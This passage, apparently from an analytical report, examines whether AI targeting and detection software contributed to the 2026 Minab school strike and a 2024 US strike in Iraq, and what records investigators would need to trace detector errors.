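On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Decoder puts the toll at about 120 children, and Klare puts it at more than 170 people, most of them students. The Maven Smart System helped select targets in the campaign, so many people suspected that AI was to blame.

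Press reports instead traced the strike mainly to old records. The building had once belonged to a military site. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes there and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the images used were seven years old, according to The New York Times. It remained unclear whether anyone had done the optional vetting before the strike.

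Better detection software alone would probably not have prevented this error. The analyst had already noticed the changes in 2019, but the warning never reached the people who needed it. An alert from a change detector could also have failed to reach them. Some targeting experts propose automatically comparing target lists with public maps and having people review any conflicts. That could catch a school that appears on a public map, whatever mistake had put it on the target list.

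AI's role is less certain than that of the records. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that intelligence maps did not show the building's civilian use, and that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Both accounts could be true if software compiled the list from records that people had failed to update. RUSI also treats the strike as a human error, but considers it almost certain that AI-enabled tools helped track the target, model the attack or choose the weapon. It adds that cuts to the offices responsible for limiting civilian harm probably made the error more likely.

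The official findings took much longer than the press reports. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Four months after the attack, Frankel (2026) wrote in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* that the full story was still unknown. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

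Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that the investigators had nearly finished their report by October, but advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff it would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest. The full findings may show that the software played a larger or smaller role than the early accounts described. Nothing in those accounts suggests that a detector failed because the terrain was unfamiliar.

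### Strikes without a record of the software

It can be hard to establish even whether a detector was involved in a strike, as a case in Iraq shows. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's computer vision had helped identify targets. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away, according to his family. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night and sent the family a letter of condolence.

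When asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. This makes the first statement much less reassuring, because the lack of an indication may only mean that nobody kept a record.

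The known facts fit several explanations. The detection software may have marked the wrong car, or it may have correctly marked a militia car while everyone overlooked the student. The student may have arrived after the last image, or people may have chosen the target without any detection software. Only some of these would count as a detection error, and linking any of them to terrain would require the images.

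Official reviews are unlikely to show whether a detection error led to a strike. Airwars has examined hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found that they focus on whether civilians were harmed and do not investigate the technology used to select the target. If a detector mistook a farm vehicle for a launcher because its training data included no such vehicles, the assessment would probably record the resulting death but not the reason for the mistake.

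To find out why the detector made an error, investigators would need the original image, the model version, the confidence score and threshold, and a record of what the analyst accepted or changed. They would also need to know which landscapes and seasons the training images covered. They could then run the same model again and compare its errors with the ones it makes on terrain it was trained on. They would have to examine the unmarked parts of the image as well, because a civilian the detector missed would appear only there.
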